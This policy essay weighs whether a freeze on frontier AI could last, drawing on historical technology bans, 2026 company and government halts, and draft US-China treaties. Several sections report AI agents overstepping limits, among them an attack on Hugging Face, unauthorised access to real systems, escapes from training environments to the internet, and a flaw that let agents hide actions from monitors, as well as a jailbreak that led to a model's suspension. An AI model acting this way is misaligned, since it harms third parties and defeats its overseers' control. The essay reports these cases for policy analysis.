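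Maas does not claim the list makes a halt to AI likely. He says past restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain road to its first profitable use, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI is profitable at intermediate stages, and many organisations build it.

The list also cannot show how often restraint works, because nobody has counted all the technologies that someone tried or was tempted to restrain, including the failures. The bans on cloning, nuclear tests, CFCs, reactors, GM crops and weapons are an even narrower selection. They are the famous cases that people on each side of the AI debate already cite, and they include few attempts that collapsed early and were forgotten. They are also not independent, since the same few great powers appear in most of them. Even if eight bans drawn at random had all survived, the true failure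 rate could still be as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence level. A sample this small can show that an outcome is possible, for example that a ban can outlive cheating by a great power, but it cannot give a probability for AI.

### The features AI shares with each case

The cases can suggest which conditions make restraint easier. The ratings here are rough, and the AI ratings describe the current frontier.

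| Technology | Economic return | Military use | Visible from outside | Cost of entry | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | low | none | no | moderate | fertility treatment |
| Heritable gene editing | low so far | none | no | low | embryo screening |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | none | high | yes | very high | underground tests |
| CFCs | high | low | yes, with air samples | low | other chemicals |
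| Nuclear power | high | indirect | yes | very high | other power sources |
| GM crops | moderate | none | partly | moderate | imports, ordinary seed |
| Biological weapons | none | doubtful | no | moderate | nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear weapons | none | very high | partly | very high | an ally's protection |
| Frontier AI | potentially very high | high | buildings yes, training no | high but falling | existing models, in part |

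AI's economic return is the strongest reason to doubt that a worldwide freeze would last. No technology in the table that promised a large return disappeared worldwide unless people had a substitute that was almost as good. Nuclear power and GM crops kept growing wherever governments allowed them. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a forum post that compares AI with nuclear power, argues that legislators will find AI harder to restrain because it pays back sooner. A company can train and release a system within a year and probably break even a few years later, while a reactor takes far longer. Bans on high-return products can also be hard to enforce. Ferguson notes that cocaine and heroin were among the most dynamic industries of the late twentieth century, although governments prohibited them almost everywhere. Frontier training is a much larger and more conspicuous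 operation than a drug laboratory, however, so the comparison fits a future of cheap training better than the present.

States defected from earlier technology bans mostly because the technology had military uses. The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban, and the states that went nuclear after 1968 did so because they feared a particular enemy. Countries that had another way to feel safe usually did not pursue these weapons. An AI freeze between the United States and China would have to make both countries feel safe without an outside protector, since neither has one.

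A large data centre is easy to spot, but the training inside it is not. AI Impacts contrasts this with nuclear reactors, which become recognisable early in construction. Atmospheric nuclear tests and CFC emissions were easier to detect because they left traces in the air of other countries, which AI training does not.

An AI freeze would be far less painful than a rollback because people could keep using their current models, the best available substitute for better ones. Nuclear powers likewise kept their arsenals under every treaty they signed. But current models would fall behind if anyone outside the freeze built better ones. CFC makers did not face this problem when they sold replacements, because their rivals' refrigerators were not becoming twice as good every year.

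AI now looks most like nuclear weapons in its barriers to entry. With nuclear weapons, a few suppliers of materials and equipment could slow everyone else. But barriers to entry are also the feature that changes fastest. Enriching uranium is easier than in 1970, but it still takes a dedicated plant and years of work, whereas the compute needed to match a given AI model falls every year.

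## Halts and restrictions tried in 2026

The bans described so far concerned other technologies, but in 2026 the American government and two American companies halted parts of AI work, mostly for days or weeks and never across the industry. These halts were too short to show much about how well a legal freeze would hold up over decades. They are better evidence of what happens when one party stops alone, because each time rivals carried on and the public could see what they released.

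### The June suspension

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, who used it to find and repair software flaws. The Commerce Department's order against foreign users came three days later. It covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees and led the company to switch off both models for everyone.

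The order gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) identified the source as Amazon, whose researchers had asked Fable 5 to look for flaws in software. The model found several and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

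Anthropic argued in its defence that its rivals' models could do the same. It named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the day of the order, and two and a half weeks later it published more results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. It also reported that CAISI's researchers considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong, but that judgement is about how hard Fable 5 is to misuse, not what rival models can do.

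In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations at Deakin University, argues that even a deliberate halt failed to contain the capability because rival systems already had it, and that a pause therefore depends on a power to stop that the world no longer has. The episode is weaker evidence than he suggests. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on an easy task that older American models could also do, and reaching last year's level is no evidence that a follower could go beyond this year's. The order also left training alone and took away a capability that people already had, which makes it a small, temporary rollback. Rollbacks are harder to enforce than freezes because, as Amir points out, rivals already have the capability.

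The suspension ended in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. In more than 99% of cases it stopped the jailbreak technique Amazon had flagged, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote of "significant progress". Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days of suspension. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) counts 19, because customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

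In return for the US lifting restrictions on its advanced AI models, Anthropic had to promise to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to bring the restrictions back.

This halt was the closest that year to the freeze Matthew Barnett feared, because a government imposed it without an end date. Barnett expected such a halt to drag on because companies would have to prove something nobody can prove. This one could have dragged on for that reason. Anthropic had said that probably no company can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that new releases would essentially stop if the government held everyone to the standard behind its order. But Lutnick asked for less than full resistance. He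 accepted a fix for one jailbreak technique and a set of promises, which Anthropic could deliver in two weeks.

Users noticed when Fable 5 became unavailable, which also gave the government a reason to hurry that it would not have in a freeze. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. A ban on training better models would take nothing away from anyone on its first day, so fewer people would press for its end. The quick reversal in June is therefore only mildly reassuring to anyone who fears a permanent freeze.

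### What rivals did while Anthropic's models were off

The day after the order, Z.ai began releasing GLM-5.2, and within a week it led the rankings of open models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. Z.ai reportedly trained it entirely on Huawei's chips. Training a large model takes much longer than a day, so the order did not cause the release, but the timing was good for Z.ai. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported new concern about how far customers could rely on American AI. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to secure its own AI.

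The Chinese model GLM-5.2 was still much weaker than the suspended Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports scores from a test in which AI agents write business documents, with 1,587 for Fable 5, 1,356 for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,266 for GLM-5.2. On the usual scale for such ratings, these scores imply that judges would prefer Fable 5's work to GLM-5.2's about 86% of the time, and Opus 4.8's to GLM-5.2's about 63% of the time. Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout the suspension, so customers who cared only about quality had no need to leave Anthropic, though those who cared about price or Washington's next order did have a reason to. Fortune (2026) reported during the suspension that DeepSeek put itself three to six months behind the best models.

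OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, gained little, because the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected to the process becoming routine. For a few weeks, Washington was holding back both of the leading American developers while a Chinese company published its best model for anyone to download.

After the episode, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, which would limit future restrictions. One of its criteria is how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools, including weaker AI models, can already do. By that criterion, a jailbreak becomes less serious once rival models catch up. Open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on AISI's hacking tests in July, so a restriction that relied on this criterion alone could lose its justification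 in about half a year. The criterion makes sense for a rule about releasing products, because blocking a product achieves little when everyone else sells an equivalent, but in a rule about training it would favour whoever was furthest behind.

### Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's halts went further than the June order because they stopped training as well as use. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the safeguards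 were good enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

OpenAI gave the details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, partly because researchers needed them to test the new safeguards, so Fortune (2026) described a pause of "some aspects" of training. OpenAI said that the new security requirements had caused great cost and delay.

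OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its later account in *Path to Astra*, which also confirms that the two-week pause covered some of Astra's training. Astra went to its first customers on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI announced a slowdown. OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 chips in its biggest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

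The next halt was stricter and shorter. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the environments it had rebuilt. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the problems they found, cut the training environments off from the internet and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new setup.

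The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) shows that OpenAI announced its restart three weeks after the fact. In Gan's example, a leader needs almost seven months to discover and answer a breakout, so a three-week delay would not ruin an agreement. But outsiders were relying on OpenAI to report its own restart, and a company or country that wanted to cheat would not announce one.

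Anthropic also cut back that summer. On 30 July it reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted hacking evaluations run by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. The pause probably overlapped with OpenAI's slowdown. If so, the two leading American companies were both holding back in August, each alarmed by its own accidents, with no agreement between them and no assurance that the other would continue.

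### How much the halts cost

| Who stopped | What stopped | How long | Released or announced meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on government orders | Use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | GLM-5.2 |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Part of Astra's development | 27 days to its release | Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
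| OpenAI, from late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | Gemini 4 Argon |

The last column shows that rivals kept launching models. Elon Musk's AI company launched Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September (9to5Mac, 2026). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before OpenAI resumed (9to5Google, 2026, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*). All of these companies must have trained their models before the halts began, so the dates are not evidence that anyone sped up to exploit OpenAI's absence. Any such effect would appear months later, in the next round of models, and nobody could separate it from everything else that had changed.

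By a rough estimate, the pauses and the new monitoring together set back work by less than two months. The pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, add up to 25 days of paused training. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors, and this extra computing continues after the pauses end. By IFP's rule of thumb, doubling compute is worth a little over three months of lead, so 20% is worth somewhat less than a month. The estimate overstates the loss because the pauses were partial, and understates it because some of the Astra work stayed off for longer than two weeks.

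Chinese models trail American ones by about six or seven months, so OpenAI could do this without losing its place to China. Its American rivals are much closer. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 level at 53 points on 7 September. By the end of the month Opus 5.5 had scored 58. A company that pauses for a few weeks can lose first place at home long before the United States loses its lead, and American law could also slow the competitor that gains. In 2026 the immediate pressure on a company that stopped came mostly from other American companies, although American politicians who oppose a pause talk about China.

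OpenAI's longest halt was on the release of a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September the company shelved the public release, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). It was still holding the model back on 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI loses sales this way but not necessarily knowledge, since its researchers can go on learning from the model. Withholding the model also keeps followers from copying it, because a Chinese company cannot distil a model without collecting its answers. Holding back releases may therefore set a company back less than halting training on its own would, though it does less to prevent accidents inside the company, where the summer's breakouts began.

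None of these halts tests the political process by which a legal freeze might become permanent. The companies that paused their own work could resume at any time and lost money until they did, a pressure that officials administering a legal freeze would not face. No halt lasted long enough for an institution or a political movement to form around it. The cases show that companies will stop for a while when they are frightened, but not how a state would behave in the tenth year of a freeze.

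### What competition did to company promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, had committed it to pause training if its models outgrew its safeguards. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This follows the logic of Gan's table, in which pausing alone brings the worst payoff, so a company would pause only when it was far enough ahead to escape the consequences.

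How often the condition would release Anthropic from its promise depends on who counts as a competitor. Anthropic usually leads Chinese developers by several months, but it rarely has a meaningful lead over OpenAI. Under either definition, others could expect less of Anthropic after the change, because the promise now lapses when a rival is close, which is when companies are most likely to cut corners.

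The AI policy newsletter *Transformer* headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), but Anthropic paused some of its training within six months, and in November it announced the delay of at least six weeks to its next flagship. Six weeks is about a fifth of the Chinese lag, so Anthropic could delay the model without much fear of China, although OpenAI and Google were close behind or level. OpenAI slowed Astra because its own framework required it. Written commitments had some force in 2026, but companies could also rewrite them, as Anthropic had in February and as OpenAI announced in August that it would.

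In July, employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked for an international effort, not just separate pledges. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to letting in outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Musk posted that Amodei was right (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*).

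The two companies volunteered for the step that would set them back least in the race, which was to let in outside evaluators. Evaluators take up staff time and may embarrass their hosts, but they do not stop a training run. Coordinating the pace of development would, but no company can do that alone. Evaluators are still useful. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI risks, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. An industry-wide agreement would need to give outsiders at least this much access, and the right to return and check that weaknesses had been repaired.

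Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). His view has some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped that year without waiting for the other. But a company that stops by itself deals only with the dangers it has noticed in its own models, and it takes its competitors into account when deciding when to restart. During the August slowdown, when OpenAI had just stopped part of its work, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that he felt great urgency to prepare for similar developments elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

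### Washington and Beijing

Coordination among American companies would be easier with the government behind it, but the government's position seemed inconsistent. In June it shut down a commercial model within hours of seeing one report. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Yet in late September President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and a few days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). These positions are compatible if the aim is to control who gets American AI rather than how fast it improves. The June order named foreigners and did not mention training.

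Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls and outside auditors but is not legally enforceable (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). An auditor might discover that a company was breaking its own safety rules, but the accord falls well short of the limit on the pace of development that Amodei had asked for.

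The government went further with China than it did at home, at least on paper. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American account said both sides had agreed on that name, but Beijing's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Beijing also said that it valued Washington's use of the other term. The name may matter later, because talks about superintelligence lead naturally to whether anyone should build it, while talks about AI in general could stay on standards and trade for years.

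The incident channel is the more concrete of the two. Amir's essay helps explain why rivals could agree on it while a pause remains out of reach. He favours restraints that benefit each side whatever the other does, and a line for explaining accidents is one of them. If an American agent escaped and attacked a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that nobody had ordered it. A country that pauses alone gets no such benefit. Amir hopes small agreements like this will build the record of good behaviour that larger ones need.

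There was little record by the end of the year. On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*), which gave the American side an official in charge. In December, after the two governments' deadline for talking again had passed, Free Press Journal still described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

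## Treaties designed to hold a freeze in place

An incident channel of unclear status is far from a treaty, but several researchers have written out what a treaty between the United States and China would have to contain. They did so partly so that governments have a text ready if events frighten them into wanting one. Alexander's reassurance to people who fear a permanent ban depends on outsiders continuing to build AI, released models staying in circulation and training getting cheaper. A treaty that could withstand all three would give those people more reason to worry.

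### A treaty run by two governments

The most complete draft treaty is the one Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025. It has 15 articles, most of them with notes on precedents. The United States and China would sit on an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. Under the council, a technical body would count chips, approve training runs and decide which research to forbid. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

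Members would have 120 days to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a declared building. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Companies would keep their hardware and could still run existing models, so inspectors would have to tell this permitted work from forbidden training. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require slow cables. If they still could not tell what a data centre was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

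Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100 chips from their size and power supply. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies make the processors, memory and chipmaking machines.

The draft's weakest part is its rule for surprise inspections. A government that suspected a hidden site could request one, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues took the idea of surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters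 of the members of its council vote to stop it. Without a similar rule, each superpower would have to rely on its own spies and on whistleblowers, whom the draft would protect with offers of asylum.

### Outsiders, released models and cheaper training

Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and somebody else perhaps a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese pause. Their draft treaty would therefore deny chips and chipmaking machines to every country that has not signed. Members could own large clusters under inspection, which gives other countries a reason to join. The draft restricts the machines more tightly than the chips, even between members. Chips last only a few years, but a country that joined, built its own factories and then left could keep making them.

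If a state went on regardless, members would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they could sabotage or attack its data centres, and other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would be an awkward case because its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues note that it already accepts nuclear inspectors without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest the same arrangement for AI inspections.

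These treaties do not try to take back released models. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of those were open. To limit how much anyone could improve them, the draft treaty would ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model that existed before it. This would have prohibited DeepSeek's conversion of V3 into R1, which used about seven times that much. Enforcing the rule against small groups would be hard. A permitted cluster of 16 H100s could reach the limit in 73 days and match R1's extra training in about 17 months. Improvement that slow would be a nuisance but probably would not threaten a freeze.

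Proponents of the treaty worry most about pressure from efficiency gains, so they would ban the research behind them. Members would forbid work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many places, and on better AI chips. They would also have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching this research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in the riskiest organisations.

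An imperfect ban could still make the cap last much longer. In the earlier example, efficiency tripled every year and closed a 500-fold gap between the cap and the best existing model in 5.7 years. If the ban slowed progress so that each tripling took two years, closing the gap would take 11 years. If each tripling took ten years, the cap would hold for 57. Nobody has measured how much such a ban would slow research, so the cap could hold for anything from a decade to a lifetime.

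Scher and colleagues cite American precedents for restricting knowledge. Since 1946 the law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and the government can impose secrecy on patents. They also cite export rules that restricted cryptography until 1996, but strong encryption software spread around the world in the 1990s despite them, which weakens the precedent. Like an encryption program, a better training method is useful to anybody with a computer, whereas a reactor design is of little use without uranium.

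Matthew Barnett warned that a long freeze would mean policing what scientists write to one another. The draft treaty does propose this, but only for a fairly small profession. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. They hope that policing this group will avoid the need to monitor everyone's computers, which they consider morally undesirable and possibly infeasible. But they concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue an unconventional approach to AI unnoticed. If one of those approaches worked, the cap and the chip register would matter little.

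They also say the agreement could fail if a government ran a covert project, or if leaders grew so afraid of somebody else's covert project that they abandoned the treaty and raced. Delay is a danger too. The draft lets people run existing models freely because they judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously able to do much AI research, but models released before a later signing might be.

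### Plan A and its covert project

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It presents this policy, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list. In the scenario, the two governments track nearly all AI chips and let companies scale up under supervision in the early 2030s. Development stops in 2035, when the models are about as able as human geniuses, and the next five years are spent on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. Development then resumes.

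Because the plan includes a restart, it is a pause and would not count towards Barnett's 10–50%. The length of the pause also reflects the limits of inspection. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, the plan assumes that untrackable computing power will take about ten years to become feasible. If the summary is right, even the designers of an elaborate tracking system don't expect chip counting alone to support a freeze of several decades.

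Plan A lets the number of chips grow enormously while governments try to slow improvements in AI methods. Inspectors can count chips, and a large legal stock makes a hidden stock less important. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one H100 chip) at the start of 2029, and about half of them do AI research. The covert project in the scenario has around 500,000, or one for every 200 that do research in the open.

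Gan's model can be used to estimate how fast such a project could move. It assumes that research capacity doubles when compute quadruples, so a project with a 200th of the compute would move at about a fourteenth of the speed. Five years of secret work would then produce about as much progress as the open laboratories had been making in four months. This is only a rough estimate, because the chip numbers are for 2029 and the pause starts six years later. Four months of progress could also be a lot if AI was improving very quickly when the pause began.

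The AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of success, because it must both stay hidden and move fast enough. As one reader objected, China would benefit from a slower United States even if its secret project failed, but it would get the same benefit by keeping the agreement. Suppose that success is worth 3.2 to the cheating state, as in Gan's game, that discovery leads to a race worth 1.0, and that a project which fails unnoticed leaves the state with the 2.5 of an intact agreement. With a 10% chance of success, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 5%. Discovery seems much more likely than that, because half a million H100s would draw 350 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city, though newer chips would do the same work with less power.

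A small hidden stock of chips gives a larger advantage under a stricter halt. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would be one for every 2,000 in legal use. If the world had dismantled its chips, the stricter option that Scher and colleagues considered, those 100,000 might be the largest stock anywhere.

### What critics say about Plan A

After the AI Futures Project announced the scenario, one critic argued that limits on data centres would not be enough while researchers could publish freely, because somebody would eventually publish a method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wanted legal penalties for sharing advances, and wanted China and the United States to station officials in each other's laboratories. One of the scenario's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI was safe, but was open to a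 stricter version if the political will appeared.

Another participant objected to keeping discoveries between the two governments. If officials from both countries learned of an extremely efficient method, each government could use it secretly, and neither could be sure that the other had not. Counting chips would then no longer reveal a violation of the agreement. The critic answered that secrecy would still gain some time, but expected extinction within three years in that situation.

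The two sides disagree most about how likely such a discovery is. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader asked whether the forecast allowed for a covert project that developed a design closer to the human brain. The reply was that sudden improvements needing far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare, and that Plan A gives no special reason to expect more of them. Gundlach's experiments, in which the largest gains grew with scale, support this view. But they cannot rule out an exception, and a single one at any point over several decades would be enough to break the freeze.

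Some participants wanted to go further than Plan A. One preferred a version that heavily restricted the supply of compute and let methods improve slowly, and thought it might by itself give 15 to 30 years of delay. Plan S, another option in the scenario, is a much longer halt, which some supporters hope would last more than 25 years. These are guesses by people who want the delay, but they have thought hard about the mechanics, and their figures are close to the thirty years Alexander got when he reduced the compute in his forecasting tool.

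According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the people who proposed Plan A individually put the chance that it happens at between 3% and 15%. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the agreement would have a 27% chance of lasting twenty years intact and a 14% chance of lasting thirty. The risk would probably change over time, since institutions might become stronger with age while tracking would become harder. Still, this is about the only estimate from people who want such a treaty to work, and it suggests that a freeze could quite possibly last a decade but is unlikely to last a generation.

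The newsletter writer Friedman thinks the politics are worse than these figures suggest. To attract Beijing, Plan A gives China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. He doubts that understanding the danger would be enough to change Chinese leaders' minds, since they might still prefer weaker AI that they controlled.

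He also thinks the plan gives each state the other's strengths. The American government would have to command private companies as quickly as Beijing does, and the Chinese government would have to open itself to outside auditors. The inspection technology is immature as well. The plan requires declarations and modifications that cover about 99% of the world's AI compute, and the project's own assessment, he reports, accepts that many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. (Even 99% of 200 million chips would leave two million unaccounted for, four times as many as the scenario's covert project has.)

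Friedman would start with notifications, limited inspections of civilian data centres and concessions that either side can reverse. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route that begins with a joint declaration and exchanges of information and adds a cap later. Both approaches are more realistic than an immediate grand bargain, and the incident channel of September 2026 would fit as a first step. But a gradual route gives chips and methods time to spread before binding limits take effect, so the eventual treaty would probably be weaker than one signed today.

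### Breakout time and the Iran deal

A treaty that lets chips continue to exist has to give its members time to react when somebody breaks it. Nuclear negotiators use the term breakout time for how long a state needs to get from its first violation to enough material for a bomb. The 2015 agreement between Iran and six other powers aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time. Before the deal, Iran could have produced enough enriched uranium for one weapon in two or three months. Under the deal, it removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and gave up nearly all its enriched uranium, which lengthened the time to about a year. The other governments did not need to trust Iran, because a year would let them notice a violation and respond.

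Applied to AI, the same idea suggests that other countries might not have enough time to respond to a violation. At the working speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, 100,000 of them could repeat the 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run behind Grok 4 in 58 days, and three million could finish a run ten times larger in under three weeks. A country that had obeyed a research ban would also need time to catch up on methods, but the response window in Gan's example is almost seven months, much longer than either run would take. To stretch the Grok 4 run to a year, a treaty would have to limit each country to about 16,000 H100s that could work together.

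Treaties can lengthen breakout time in several ways. Under the MIRI draft, the council could limit annual chip production to replacements and modest growth, so that no member could stockpile chips for a sudden exit. Such a limit would also stop the clock in Gan's model. The commentary mentions stronger devices that the draft leaves out, such as switches that let each superpower shut down the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Key data centres could also be located in third countries, which could seize them if a member left the treaty. Friedman says Plan A would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, and complains that it treats both hosts as convenient locations.

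The Iran deal ended because the United States lost interest in it. President Trump withdrew in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and by early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put its breakout time at about 12 days. A long breakout time protects an agreement against cheating, but not against a newly elected government that wants to leave. Friedman argues more generally that monitoring can show whether a state has broken its obligations but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting them.

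### Sabotage as enforcement

Some strategists think rivals could restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that saw a rival close to building AI that could dominate it would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence, and combine it with controls to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states. They do not propose a freeze, but if the threat worked, it would hold back every country, including those that had signed no treaty.

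Nuclear deterrence works partly because nobody can mistake a nuclear attack. Training a model gives no such signal, so a government would have to judge from outside how close its rival was to a decisive capability. It could end up attacking an ordinary commercial data centre, or waiting until an attack was pointless. Friedman has a related objection to the exposed data centres in Plan A. Nuclear forces deter because they can survive a first strike, whereas data centres that the other side can easily destroy give both sides a reason to act first in a crisis, perhaps because of a false alarm.

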